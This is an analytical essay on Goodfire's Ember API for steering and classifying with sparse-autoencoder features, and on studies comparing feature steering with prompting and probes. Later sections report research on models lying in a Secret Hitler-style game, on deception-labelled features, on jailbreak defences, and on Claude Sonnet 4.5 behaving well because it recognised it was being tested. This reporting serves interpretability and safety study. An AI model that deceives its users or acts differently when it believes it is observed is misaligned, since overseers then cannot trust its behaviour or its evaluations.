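Goodfire's companion post, *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, includes an example of steering. The team repeatedly asked Llama about the Andromeda Galaxy, raising the strength of a pirate feature slightly each time. Claude scored each answer for coherence and for sounding like a pirate, on a scale from 0 to 100 in units Goodfire called centiClaudes.

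At a strength of 0.4, a few bits of pirate speech appeared. At about 0.5, the style changed completely and the score jumped. At 0.6, most of the facts were still right, but the size of the galaxy was wrong. At 1.0, many facts were wrong, and some quantities were in nautical units such as knots and far too small for a galaxy. By 1.4, every factual claim was wrong, though the score was still high.

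The useful range in this example was therefore narrow. Below 0.4 little happened, and from 0.6 upwards the answers contained errors, although 1.0 is still within the typical range given in Goodfire's reference pages. Anyone can notice that the model is talking like a pirate, but only a reader who already knows some astronomy can tell that the numbers are wrong. A company that steered a support chatbot to be friendlier would have the same problem, without a clue as obvious as knots to alert it to the errors.

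The beta guide may contain a milder case. With a joke feature nudged by 0.5, the small model gave the distance to the Moon as about 2,000 miles. The actual distance is about 239,000 miles, and 2,000 miles is close to the Moon's diameter. Goodfire did not print an unsteered answer to the same question, so the model might have made the same mistake without steering.

Goodfire said that nobody knew how steering damages a model's recall of facts. Part of the cause could be that steering weakens the information already in the residual stream. Each layer of Llama reads a copy of the stream rescaled to a standard length. If the stream has length 10 and steering adds a vector of length 10 at right angles to it, the total length becomes $\sqrt{10^2 + 10^2} \approx 14.1$. After rescaling, the original contents, including whatever the model had retrieved about Andromeda, have only 71% of their former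 strength. A larger steering vector would weaken them further.

Crowding-out would not explain the use of knots, though. A pirate in a story might well measure a galaxy in knots, so some of the errors could come from playing the character. Prompting the unsteered model to describe Andromeda in a pirate's voice would separate the two explanations. If it gets the facts right, steering caused the errors. Goodfire's example lacks this comparison, which would also have shown whether steering worked any better than prompting.

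Claude scored the answers as the team had asked. The answer at 1.4 was presumably fluent and sounded like a pirate, and the instructions did not mention truth. Such a score is a poor basis for choosing a setting because it gives no reason to prefer 0.6 to 1.4. This mattered beyond one example, since Goodfire had largely switched to evaluation by language models so that it could test steering at scale. The team suggested adding a check for factual accuracy, but expected that other problems might remain undiscovered, and concluded that people still needed to read the steered outputs.

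### The sentiment classifier

Goodfire also promoted features as building blocks for classifiers. Its launch demonstration used a decision tree to sort financial news into good and bad. The tree checked, one at a time, whether the activations of three features in Llama 3.1 8B were above set thresholds. The features represented partial ownership stakes, gradual improvement and business expansion. Goodfire reported 75% accuracy "with minimal tuning". It also said that early tests suggested such classifiers were faster and cheaper than prompting with examples or fine-tuning, and that they might work better on new data than fine-tuned classifiers, but it gave no figures for these claims.

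Goodfire's *Decision Trees with Features* includes a beta version of the code, which readers can use to check how the method worked. That version ran on the older Llama 3 8B and ended up with different features, so its results are not those of the 75% run.

The code drops neutral news items, which makes the task easier than sorting real news. It runs a contrastive search on 100 positive and 100 negative items and keeps 85 candidate features. Then it measures those features on 150 items of each kind, sets aside half of the 300 items for testing, and trains a tree on every possible set of one, two or three features, including 98,770 sets of three. The code reports the tree that did best on the test items.

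That last step is a serious flaw, because test items should play no part in choosing the classifier. On 150 items, a tree's accuracy can easily be four percentage points too high or too low by chance, and picking the best of nearly 100,000 trees favours those that scored too high. The contrastive search had also used two thirds of the items, along with their correct answers. Both problems make the score higher than it would be on fresh news.

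Even so, the score was modest. The best tree with three features had an F1 of 0.73. F1 combines correct positives (TP), false positives (FP) and missed positives (FN), and a perfect classifier scores 1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

The code also prints balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positive items and the share of negative items that the tree got right, which was 0.69. Together, the printed scores are enough to work out the underlying counts. The test half had 72 positive and 78 negative items, and the tree got 64 of the positive ones right but only 38 of the negative ones:

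$$F_1 = \frac{128}{128 + 40 + 8} \approx 0.73, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{64 + 38}{150} = 68\%.$$

So it labelled more than half of the bad news as good. F1 penalizes this only lightly, since a classifier that labelled every item positive would have scored 0.65. The best tree with only two features had a slightly lower F1 but classified 105 items correctly, three more than the winning tree.

The 68% and 75% figures are hard to interpret because the demonstration has no baseline. The most obvious baseline is Llama's own answer. The code extracts features while Llama processes a prompt asking whether the news is good or bad for investors, but it doesn't use Llama's answer, which would have taken about one more token to generate. A probe trained on the raw activations would have shown whether the SAE contributed anything, and a simple count of positive and negative words would have shown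 whether the task needed a language model.

Anthropic trained classifiers to recognise biology-related text, some on features and others on raw activations, and published the results in the Transformer Circuits Thread, its site for interpretability research. The classifiers built on features did best on a synthetic test set, but those built on raw activations did slightly better on a set called "human". There was therefore little reason to prefer features on accuracy alone.

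The better argument for features is that people can read the classifier, as Goodfire's code illustrates. The winning tree used features labelled "Currency symbols and abbreviations", "Ending or terminating relationships, employment, or accounts" and "Suppressed or internalized negative emotions". The second makes sense for bad news, but the first looked odd, so Goodfire checked its neighbours, found that they were mostly about measurements and quantities, and concluded that the feature had to do with precise numbers. An analyst who sees this can guess that the tree will fail on news written in another style, which they couldn't tell from a probe on raw activations.

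### One dictionary for two jobs

Goodfire found that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that is good for steering is usually not the best one for classifying. In its experience, steering works better with an SAE from around the middle of the model that has a smaller dictionary and fewer features active at once. Classifying is likely to benefit from a larger dictionary taken from an early or late layer, depending on the task.

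The size of the dictionary probably matters because a large one tends to divide a concept into many specific features. It might have separate features for pirates in films, pirate speech and piracy off Somalia. That helps with classification, because a classifier can use only the features relevant to its task. But someone who wants the model to talk like a pirate would have to find and raise several features at once, whereas in a small dictionary one feature may cover most of the concept.

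For steering, a middle layer is a compromise. Early layers have not yet extracted much information about the text, and after a late layer the model has little processing left to turn a changed concept into a fluent answer. A classifier doesn't depend on the later layers, so it can use whichever layer represents the property most clearly.

Goodfire suggested that two newer designs, crosscoders and Matryoshka SAEs, might together resolve the conflict. Crosscoders learn a single dictionary for many layers at once. Matryoshka SAEs learn nested dictionaries, so that a small set of broad features works on its own and the rest add detail. Meanwhile, Ember used one SAE per model, at one layer, for both jobs. Goodfire's map of the 70B dictionary showed clusters of features for finely distinguished types of behaviour, but the team had not yet verified that steering with these features had distinct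 effects.

### The features Goodfire removed

Goodfire excluded about 30% of the SAE features for the 8B model from Ember, and 3.5% for the 70B model. Both figures include dead features, which had no use, so the number of harmful features can't be calculated from them. The gap between the models may be mostly due to the number of dead features in the smaller model.

Most of the harmful features related to graphic descriptions of criminal content. They came from the LMSYS chat data that Goodfire had used for training, some of which is unpleasant. McGrath writes in *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* that the company filtered out features related to harmful or dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviours. Goodfire also filtered users' messages and the models' replies. This was necessary because removing a feature from the menu doesn't change the model, so a user could still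 try to get the same content with an ordinary prompt.

Moderation also made safety work harder, because a feature that is active on violent content can help detect it as well as produce it. Goodfire's reference pages show how to stop a reply by searching for "inappropriate content" and setting a threshold on the top result, but features of that kind were the most likely to be missing. Search always returns its closest match, so a developer might have received a weak substitute without knowing it. Safety researchers could write to Goodfire to request the unfiltered features, and the company decided case by case.

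Goodfire judged that publishing SAEs for these models would not meaningfully increase the risk of biological weapons or mass persuasion, because the models were not capable enough. It promised to develop safety evaluations as it moved to larger models.

### Prices and limits

Ember was cheap and open to anyone with an API key. During the closed beta, Goodfire's *Trial Pricing* listed rates of $0.18 per million tokens for the 8B model and $0.88 for the 70B, counting both input and output. Goodfire charged only for input tokens when users read features from a conversation. According to Contrary Research, the prices had roughly doubled by August 2025, to $0.35 and $1.90.

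DigitalOcean, an ordinary cloud host, charged $0.198 and $0.65 in 2026 for the same two models without any interpretability tools. The comparison is rough, because the dates differ and the price of running a given model tends to fall, but it suggests that Ember's customers paid two to three times the normal rate for access to features.

Ember's rate limits restricted its use more than its prices did. Contrary Research reported that each organisation could process up to 50,000 tokens a minute across all of Ember's functions. An organisation could also make up to 30 requests a minute to Auto Steer or to the tool that built conditions from a description, and up to 1,000 a minute to simple functions such as search. If a typical exchange takes 1,000 tokens, the token limit allowed 50 exchanges a minute, which is enough for a research project but far too few for a popular app.

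The same limits capped what Goodfire could earn from each customer. An organisation that used its full allowance every minute would process 72 million tokens a day, costing about $137 on the 70B model, or roughly $4,100 a month. At these rates, a customer could become a major source of income for Goodfire only by negotiating a higher limit or buying something other than the public API.

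## Tests of feature steering and detection, 2024 to 2025

Customers of Goodfire's Ember paid extra to use Llama's features for steering the model and detecting things in text. Prompting and plain probes can do both more cheaply. From late 2024, several research groups compared the methods, mostly on models and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) other than Goodfire's.

### Steering against prompting

The broadest comparison was *AxBench*, which a Stanford group released in January 2025. It used Google's small chat models Gemma 2 2B and 9B and the SAEs Google had published for them. The team used 500 feature labels as concepts for each layer it tested. It then tested whether each steering method could make the model work a concept into its answers to ordinary instructions.

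A language model judged every answer from 0 to 2 on three points: whether the concept was there ($s_c$), whether the answer followed the instruction ($s_i$), and whether it was fluent ($s_f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$s = \frac{3}{1/s_c + 1/s_i + 1/s_f}.$$

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall, and an answer with a zero on any of the three gets 0. A method therefore scores equally badly whether it leaves the concept out or ruins the answer by forcing it in. For each concept, the team tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions, then tested the best strength on five other instructions.

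The simplest rival to an SAE feature is a difference in means. A researcher averages the model's activations over texts that contain the concept, averages them again over texts that don't, and subtracts:

$$w = \bar{h}_{+} - \bar{h}_{-}.$$

Adding a multiple of $w$ to the residual stream steers the model, much as adding a feature's direction does. Learning $w$ requires labelled examples, which can be cheap. For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 training examples that contained it, at less than $0.00006 apiece, or under one cent in total. The 72 examples without the concept were Gemma's ordinary answers, which the team reused for every concept.

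The table gives averages over two layers in each model. The detection column gives AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen passage with the concept above a randomly chosen one without it, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, the best fine-tuning method | 0.741 | not tested |
| LoRA, fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 0.615 | not tested |
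| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both jobs | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | not tested | 0.914 |

On average, prompting scored more than five times as high as SAE steering, and the gap was wider in the larger model. Prompting rose from about 0.71 on Gemma 2B to 1.07 on Gemma 9B, presumably because the larger model follows instructions better, while the SAE score stayed at about 0.165.

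Every concept was the label of one of the SAEs' own features, which should have helped the SAEs. But the labels came from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, whose automatic descriptions tend to name particular words and miss broader ideas. The Stanford team thought this explained at least part of the poor result. Goodfire could also have objected that Google had not trained its SAEs on chatbot conversations, since doing so had made a large difference to Goodfire's SAEs.

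*Mind the Coherence Gap*, a blog post about a week-long project, tested Ember directly. In January 2025 it ran Auto Steer on both Llama models with ten goals, such as "be funny", and 30 prompts for each goal. Auto Steer generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds features that distinguish them, and optimises the values to set those features to. The post compared this method with adding the goal's wording to the end of the prompt. GPT-4o-mini graded the answers for behaviour and coherence, each from 1 to 5.

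Prompting generally matched or beat Auto Steer on behaviour without harming coherence. Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points. One story about a magical forest, steered towards creativity, began "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas creative spark". Combining the two methods changed behaviour the most but still lowered coherence.

On the 70B model, searching for features and having Llama pick three of the top ten worked better than Auto Steer, so part of the problem was how Auto Steer chose its features. The author called the numbers directional, and Goodfire updated its software after the test. The test is still the most direct evidence about the product, and its results agree with *AxBench*.

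### What steering does to everything else

Steering may produce the intended behaviour but make a model worse at something nobody tested. Anthropic checked for this in October 2024, using 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics. Exam accuracy held up for all 29 at steering strengths from −5 to 5, which left open what steering could achieve within that range.

Raising the "Multiple perspectives and balance" feature to a steering strength of 5 reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% on BBQ, a set of questions that tests for stereotypes. The model answered the questions as accurately as before, but its overall bias score fell by only about 3%. On political questions, moving an anti-abortion feature from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%.

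The features' labels didn't reliably predict these effects. Turning up "Gender bias awareness" increased gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active on text about age. The anti-abortion feature raised anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature about immigration raised them by 3.9%.

Prompts can also have side effects. In a small additional test on abortion and immigration, Anthropic found that prompting was about as well targeted as steering. The measurements were noisy, with only ten samples per question. Anthropic had also steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered.

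In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) found that steering had much worse side effects. They wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small open model from Microsoft, to refuse dangerous requests more often. To find a suitable feature, they asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, which it refused to write. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens of that refusal. They clamped candidates from this set to high values, tested them on 250 other prompts, and kept the one that increased refusals most reliably.

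| Phi-3 Mini | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| With a safety instruction | 69.5% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The refusal rates are for WildGuard, a set of prompts that includes many jailbreaks. The safety instruction raised correct refusals by 11 percentage points and wrong refusals by 12. Clamping the feature to 10 raised them by 32 and 35 points, nearly the same ratio. On this set, the feature acted like a much stronger version of the instruction, except that clamping it also made the model worse at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

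On harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, the instruction caused wrong refusals 55% of the time, compared with 36% for the clamp at 10. Against jailbreaks spread over several messages, the instruction cut the attacker's success rate from 56% to 29%, and the stronger clamp cut it to 33%.

The team found no case of the steered model refusing an exam question, so refusals did not cause the lower exam scores. On MMLU, the model chose answer C far too often. Steering a feature for Western philosophy, which has no obvious link to safety, could harm performance even more. With that feature turned up, the model claimed that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Steering refusal in Llama 3.1 8B similarly lowered its MMLU score, from 68% to 59%.

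An obvious remedy is to steer only when necessary, and O'Brien and colleagues made a first attempt at this using a separate prompt classifier. Goodfire's jailbreak defence also worked this way, so it plausibly did not worsen responses to ordinary requests. But such a defence depends on how accurately its detector identifies jailbreaks.

### Detecting a known concept

*AxBench* suggests that labels are the weak point in detection. Choosing a feature by its label gave an AUROC of 0.695, and choosing it with labelled examples gave 0.917. A developer with labelled examples can also skip the SAE and take a difference in means or train a probe, both of which detected concepts better still. The detection test was fairly easy, though, since counting words scored 0.914. GPT-4o-mini wrote the passages that contained the concept, and it probably used many telltale words. Choosing features with labelled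 examples slightly lowered the steering score.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers built on SAE features of Gemma 2 9B with classifiers built on the raw activations. They used 113 existing yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They also tested conditions in which SAEs ought to help, including scarce data, wrong labels and very few positive examples, and found no consistent advantage. They had wanted the SAEs to perform better, and in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* they describe being "initially tricked by promising results" that disappeared whenever they looked harder for a strong baseline.

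A probe on raw activations can use any pattern in its training data, including accidental ones. Google DeepMind's interpretability team hoped that a classifier limited to a few meaningful features would be less likely to use accidental patterns, and would therefore cope better with new kinds of data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested this in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025).

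The task was to detect harmful intent from the activations of Gemma 2 9B. The team trained on 4,046 prompts, some with jailbreaks added, and tested on 3,850 prompts from other sources with other jailbreaks. The prompts included harmless requests that contain harmful text, such as one for synonyms of the key words in a dangerous request. A keyword filter would presumably misclassify many of these.

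The linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.999 on the new data. The best single SAE feature could not fit the training data. A classifier using around 20 features fit it and did well on fresh prompts of the same kind, but it lost more accuracy than the probe on new kinds of prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

The team checked whether their SAEs were at fault. Google's original SAEs had not been trained on the model's side of conversations, so the team trained them further on chats, which closed about half the gap. They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the real activations. Its AUROC on the new data was 0.048 lower with the original SAE and 0.039 lower with the retrained one, which suggests that both SAEs discard some of the information about harmful intent.

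Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that this was not a fair test of SAEs, because even a perfect dictionary, with every concept in the model, might not produce classifiers that generalise better than a probe. The DeepMind team replied that harmful intent matters in practice, and that a gap this large suggests the dictionary lacks the right concept. Another reader suggested that the model's concept of harm may differ slightly from that of the people who labelled the data. The probe would then perform better because it learns the labellers' concept, while the SAE might be the better guide to what the model will do. That would make SAEs useful to researchers who want to understand the model, but a company that wants to filter requests by its own rules would have reason to use the probe.

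### Better features and better dictionaries

If labels are misleading, a platform could choose features by what they do. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, proposed a quick way to measure this. They multiply a feature's direction by the model's output matrix, which gives the 20 tokens that the feature should promote most. Then they turn the feature up strongly on the neutral words "In my experience," and check whether any of those tokens becomes likely. The output score is the change in

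$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked of those tokens, $r$ is its rank and $|V|$ is the size of the vocabulary.

One example feature promotes the word "hair" and has an output score of 0.81. When steered with it at a suitable strength, the model continued "She saw" with a description of a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess. Another feature is active on the word "primary" and has an output score of almost zero. Steering with it had no useful effect at moderate strengths, and at a high strength the model repeated "school", as though the last word had been "primary".

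Features with high output scores were mostly in the last third of Gemma's layers. Ember's SAEs were slightly earlier, at about 60% of Llama's depth. The earlier position may not have mattered much, because the score depends on a short list of tokens and would probably underrate a feature for something like sarcasm, which has no distinctive vocabulary.

On *AxBench*'s concepts for Gemma 9B, keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.191 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.140 to 0.470 at layer 31. The filtered scores are close to LoRA's 0.602 and 0.580, but only about half of prompting's.

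However, much of the improvement did not come from the filter. When Arad and colleagues repeated the experiment without it, they already got 0.293 and 0.387, possibly because they drew different instructions or the judge was inconsistent. These higher starting scores account for three quarters of the gain at layer 31. *AxBench*'s low scores for SAEs are evidently not very stable, but the variation is too small to overturn prompting's lead.

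Two studies from 2026 also improved the choice of features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic labels with tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on posts in Stack Exchange forums. They matched each tag to features that were active on the tagged posts, and kept the best 50 pairs. On several forums, steering with these features did about as well as LoRA did in *AxBench*, but prompting still did better. They describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in production. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* reports that including related features can work better than using only the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour.

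Both Arad and colleagues and Jørgensen and Hansen obtained their best scores partly by leaving out concepts that had no good feature. A minimum output score of just 0.01 excluded about 60% of a random sample of features. Researchers can reasonably do this to show that some features steer well, but a customer usually has a concept already in mind, and the filter may remove its feature.

Better SAEs might also help, but there was less evidence for this. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that newer designs reconstruct activations more accurately, but that this is not a reliable sign of usefulness. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) is somewhat more encouraging. It describes steering a model towards six levels of thinking from Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme that teachers use, and scoring the results with *AxBench*'s method. Optimising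 sparse features gave the best result on five of the six levels, but optimising the raw activations in the same way came close (1.389 against 1.399 on one level), so most of the benefit there came from the optimisation.

### Concepts nobody has named in advance

In all these tests, the researchers knew what they were looking for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is why SAEs lost to prompting and probes. If researchers can name a concept, they can ask for it in a prompt or collect examples for a probe. They can't do either when they are trying to find out which topics make people click on a headline, or what a model represents while it adds two numbers. An SAE supplies candidate concepts, and researchers can look for those that predict the result.

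The DeepMind team found that one of the best SAE features for separating harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmless set contained questions and the harmful set only instructions, so a classifier could have succeeded by checking the punctuation. The team fixed the data before training its final classifiers, so the probe that outperformed the SAE also benefited from this discovery.

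This use doesn't require an SAE for the model a company runs, because the fault is in the data. A customer using a closed model could in principle have checked its training data with Ember's Llama features.

Other methods can do this work too. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults by looking at the texts that most strongly activate an ordinary probe. Marks noted that searching the training data by meaning had also worked well in an exercise where researchers tried to uncover a model's hidden goal. Rajamanoharan, of the DeepMind team, thought it unclear whether SAEs generate better hypotheses than methods that need less access to the model and no expensive training beforehand.

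The Google DeepMind team decided in early 2025 to give SAE research a lower priority. In December, it recommended in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that researchers choose a practical task, try the simplest methods first, and use complicated ones only when those fail. The team still considered SAEs powerful for discovering unexpected things, but for a question that is already clear, it recommended building a dataset instead.

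When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, largely because the model recognised that it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction representing this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Steering was useful here because the usual alternative, writing tests realistic enough to fool the model, would have been very hard. But the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did not improve on it.

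*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a later critique, argues that this approach rewards whatever improves a measurement, even if nobody understands the model any better. This is a serious concern for a research field, but it matters less to a company deciding what to pay for.

### What a buyer could have concluded

By the end of 2025, a company that knew what it wanted to change or detect in a model had little reason to begin with SAE features. It was better off trying a prompt and then fine-tuning to change the model's behaviour, or collecting examples and training a probe to detect something. In 2024, Ho had promoted feature steering as "zero data, no-code fine-tuning", but prompting needs no data or code either, and in *AxBench* the data for a simple fine-tune cost less than a cent per concept. Real business data would cost more, but rarely enough to justify the loss of coherence that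 steering causes.

Most of this evidence came from models with 9 billion parameters or fewer, and only the week-long project tested Ember's 70B model. A buyer could therefore have expected better results from a larger model or a better dictionary, but would have had to check by comparing them with the results from a prompt and a probe.

A company had more reason to pay if it didn't know what was wrong. Someone investigating a strange failure or a suspicious dataset could get useful leads from a searchable list of features, and a misleading label would do less harm because a person would check each lead before acting on it. But a research team doing this work might need the tool for a few weeks at a time, which would not bring in the steady traffic that an API needs if it charges by the token.

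## What customers and researchers used the tools for, 2024 to early 2026

Some of Goodfire's users paid by the token to call Ember from their own programs. Others worked with Goodfire's researchers on a project, usually about a scientific model. The Japanese internet group Rakuten later ran the result of its project on real customer messages. Goodfire used the Ember name for much of this collaborative work too, so a customer story that mentions Ember may not involve the API.

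Early users of Ember included Haize Labs, which stress-tests AI models, and Apollo Research, which evaluates them for deceptive behaviour. Two 2025 studies used Goodfire's hosted tools to steer features with labels about deception, and reached very different conclusions.

### Do deception features control deception?

Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, studied when models claim to have experiences. They told chat models to "focus on any focus itself" and to keep feeding their output back in as input, then asked what the direct experience was, if any. Models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families described an experience in 66% to 100% of trials. Except for Claude 4 Opus, the models almost never did so after a prompt about Roman history or about consciousness as a concept.

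The models might have been role-playing in response to a strange prompt. Testing this required access to a model's activations, so the team used Llama 3.3 70B through Goodfire's API. They chose features whose labels concerned deception and role play, such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". If claims of experience are role play, turning these features up should produce more such claims.

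In each trial, Berg and colleagues set two to four of the features together, either to values between −0.6 and −0.4 or to values between 0.4 and 0.6. They then asked Llama, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" and urged it to be honest. Llama said yes in 48 of 50 trials with the features turned down and in 8 of 50 with them turned up. The researchers suggest that the model may be role-playing when it denies having experiences.

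Some of their checks suggest that the effect is specific. The same edits produced no claims of experience after the control prompts, so they didn't just make Llama more likely to say yes. They also had little effect on violent or sexual content, which is evidence that they don't undo safety training in general. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions, Llama scored 0.44 with the features turned down and 0.20 with them turned up.

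The TruthfulQA result is weaker than it looks because it compares two steered versions of the model. Steering a refusal feature had roughly halved Phi-3 Mini's exam score, so the lower score here could mean that steering damaged the model, not that it made the model dishonest. The interpretation also depends on the feature labels. Developers train chat models to deny being conscious, and Berg and colleagues accept that turning the features down may have weakened that training. They also point out that a model could copy human descriptions of experience from its training text without representing this as role play. They do not claim that current models are conscious.

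*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested deception labels on models that were lying, using a scenario adapted from the party game Secret Hitler. The model reads an invented record of earlier rounds in which it is the secret leader of one team, and the other players demand to know which side it is on. It will probably lose if it tells the truth but may win if it lies. All 38 models in the study lied at least once.

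The team then searched Goodfire's dashboard for Llama 3.3 70B and tried more than 100 features related to deception, but none stopped the lying. In one version of the game, Llama was secretly the Slugmaster and kept claiming to be a Snail. Setting "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", one of the features in Berg and colleagues' study, to −1 or +1 made no difference. The controls did work for simpler concepts; turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning them.

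DeLeeuw and colleagues also looked at which features were active during the lies, using Google's SAEs for its Gemma models. Features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" were usually inactive. Only one, about secrecy in interactions, activated reliably.

These results are preliminary, with only 2 to 30 trials per model. Bluffing is part of the game, so a model that lies in it may be following its role. The same features might behave differently when a model lies to a user. Duplicate features could also be part of the explanation, because Goodfire had found that preventing a behaviour often meant suppressing several features at once.

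The two studies' results could both be correct, because a feature could change how Llama answers questions about itself without affecting whether it bluffs in a game. But Berg and colleagues treat the features as part of a general mechanism for honesty, and the game results make that harder to believe.

In a second experiment, which did not use the deception labels, DeLeeuw and colleagues gave Llama 149 prompts that presented an opportunity to trade on inside information. They compared feature activations when it traded with those when it refused. The two groups formed separate clusters, but the features that differed most included "Securities market regulation" and "Quantity fields in structured data". An order has to include a quantity, so the clusters may reflect the content of the text more than any dishonesty.

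*Exploitation Without Deception* (2026) describes steering the same 70B model with features for antisocial traits, which again had no effect on deception. The study used only five samples per condition, and turning features down sometimes raised narcissism instead of lowering it.

Researchers could also work without the API, because Goodfire released its SAEs for both Llama models as free downloads in January 2025. The downloads remained usable after Goodfire closed the API in February 2026. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) used these SAEs, along with Google's Gemma SAEs, to measure how often a model resists steering by a randomly chosen feature. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 3.8% of 4,877 trials, and each of the four smaller models did so in less than 1%.

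Having the files also let the researchers in that study add the 70B SAE's directions at layer 33, which gave better results than adding them at layer 50, where Ember applied them. If the earlier layer is better in general, studies that relied on the API may have underestimated what these features can do.

### Rakuten's filter for personal information

Rakuten is the clearest case of a customer putting Goodfire's methods into regular use. The two companies began working together in 2024. Rakuten wanted to find and remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses from people's messages to its AI agents before passing the text on. According to Goodfire's *How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, one aim was to keep this information from reaching outside model providers. The system only detects personal information and doesn't steer anything.

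The filter had to work in both Japanese and English, miss as little personal information as possible, and be cheap to run, because it would check every message. The hardest requirement was that Rakuten didn't want to train it on customers' real personal information. Goodfire therefore had to train it on messages written by a language model and hope it would work on real ones, which Goodfire couldn't access.

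Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten*, which staff of both companies wrote in October 2025, describes the method. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, runs alongside the main model that talks to the customer. Llama reads each message in chunks of up to 128 tokens. For every token, the system takes the activation vector $h$ after layer 12 and computes

$$z = \mathrm{BatchTopK}(W_{enc}\,h), \qquad p = \mathrm{clf}(z).$$

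Here $z$ contains the feature activations, and the classifier $\mathrm{clf}$ uses them to assign the token to one of the four types of personal information or to none. The method doesn't use the SAE's decoder because nothing needs to go back into the model. BatchTopK replaces the sparsity penalty with a fixed average number of active features per token. With an average of two and a batch of three tokens, it keeps the six strongest activations in the batch, so one token might keep four and the others one each.

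Goodfire trained a new SAE with 32,768 features on English and Japanese web text rather than using the public API's SAE, which read layer 19. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. For comparison, Goodfire trained ordinary probes on the raw activations and more elaborate probes that can combine information from several tokens. It also fine-tuned DeBERTa, a language model much smaller than Llama.

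Goodfire tested each method on synthetic messages like those in the training data, on a mixture closer to real messages, and on real messages from Rakuten. The real messages varied more in length and format and contained a different mix of personal information. The main measure was recall, the share of personal information, such as names and addresses, that the system found. Among the probes, those built on SAE features did best, and they lost much less accuracy than ordinary probes when tested on real messages instead of synthetic ones.

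The fine-tuned DeBERTa tied with the SAE probe on exact matches, which require marking precisely the right tokens, and beat it on partial matches, which require marking only half of them. Neither measure quite suits a privacy filter. Marking six of an address's ten tokens counts as a partial match even though four get through, and a filter that marks all ten plus one harmless word fails the exact match even though it leaks nothing private.

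Many companies would look for personal information by prompting a large language model to act as a judge. Goodfire found that its probe was about 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1, with comparable accuracy. (Its customer story gives the range as 15 to 500.) The probe's F1 score was 96%, compared with 51% when Goodfire simply prompted Llama 3.1 8B to do the task, so Llama's activations contained a lot of information that prompting did not extract. Goodfire also reported lower latency than with large judges, but gave no figures.

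The savings come from using a small model, and an ordinary probe on Llama would have been just as cheap. The SAE improved performance on real messages, which surprised Goodfire because Kantamneni et al. and Smith et al. had found no such advantage. Goodfire thought the reason might be that its synthetic training data differed more from the real data than in the earlier tests, or that its smaller dictionary split concepts less finely. It had also classified single tokens instead of whole prompts, and much of its data was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support.

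Japanese may be an important part of the explanation. In a test on synthetic data, SAE probes did better than ordinary ones in Japanese and in the two languages combined, but not in English alone. This fits the earlier results, which came from English, but the comparison is loose because Goodfire used different SAEs for the different languages. In another test, Goodfire deliberately mislabelled between 1% and 50% of the personal information in the training data. The SAE probes were generally more robust to these errors than ordinary ones, even in English.

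Goodfire said that in some contexts customers shouldn't choose the SAE probe over DeBERTa, but argued that probes are easy to extend. If Rakuten later wants to detect passport numbers, it can train another small classifier on activations that Llama already computes, without changing the existing classifiers. A fine-tuned model would need more training, which might make it worse at its old tasks. This is a good argument for a company with dozens of such rules, but it applies to ordinary probes too.

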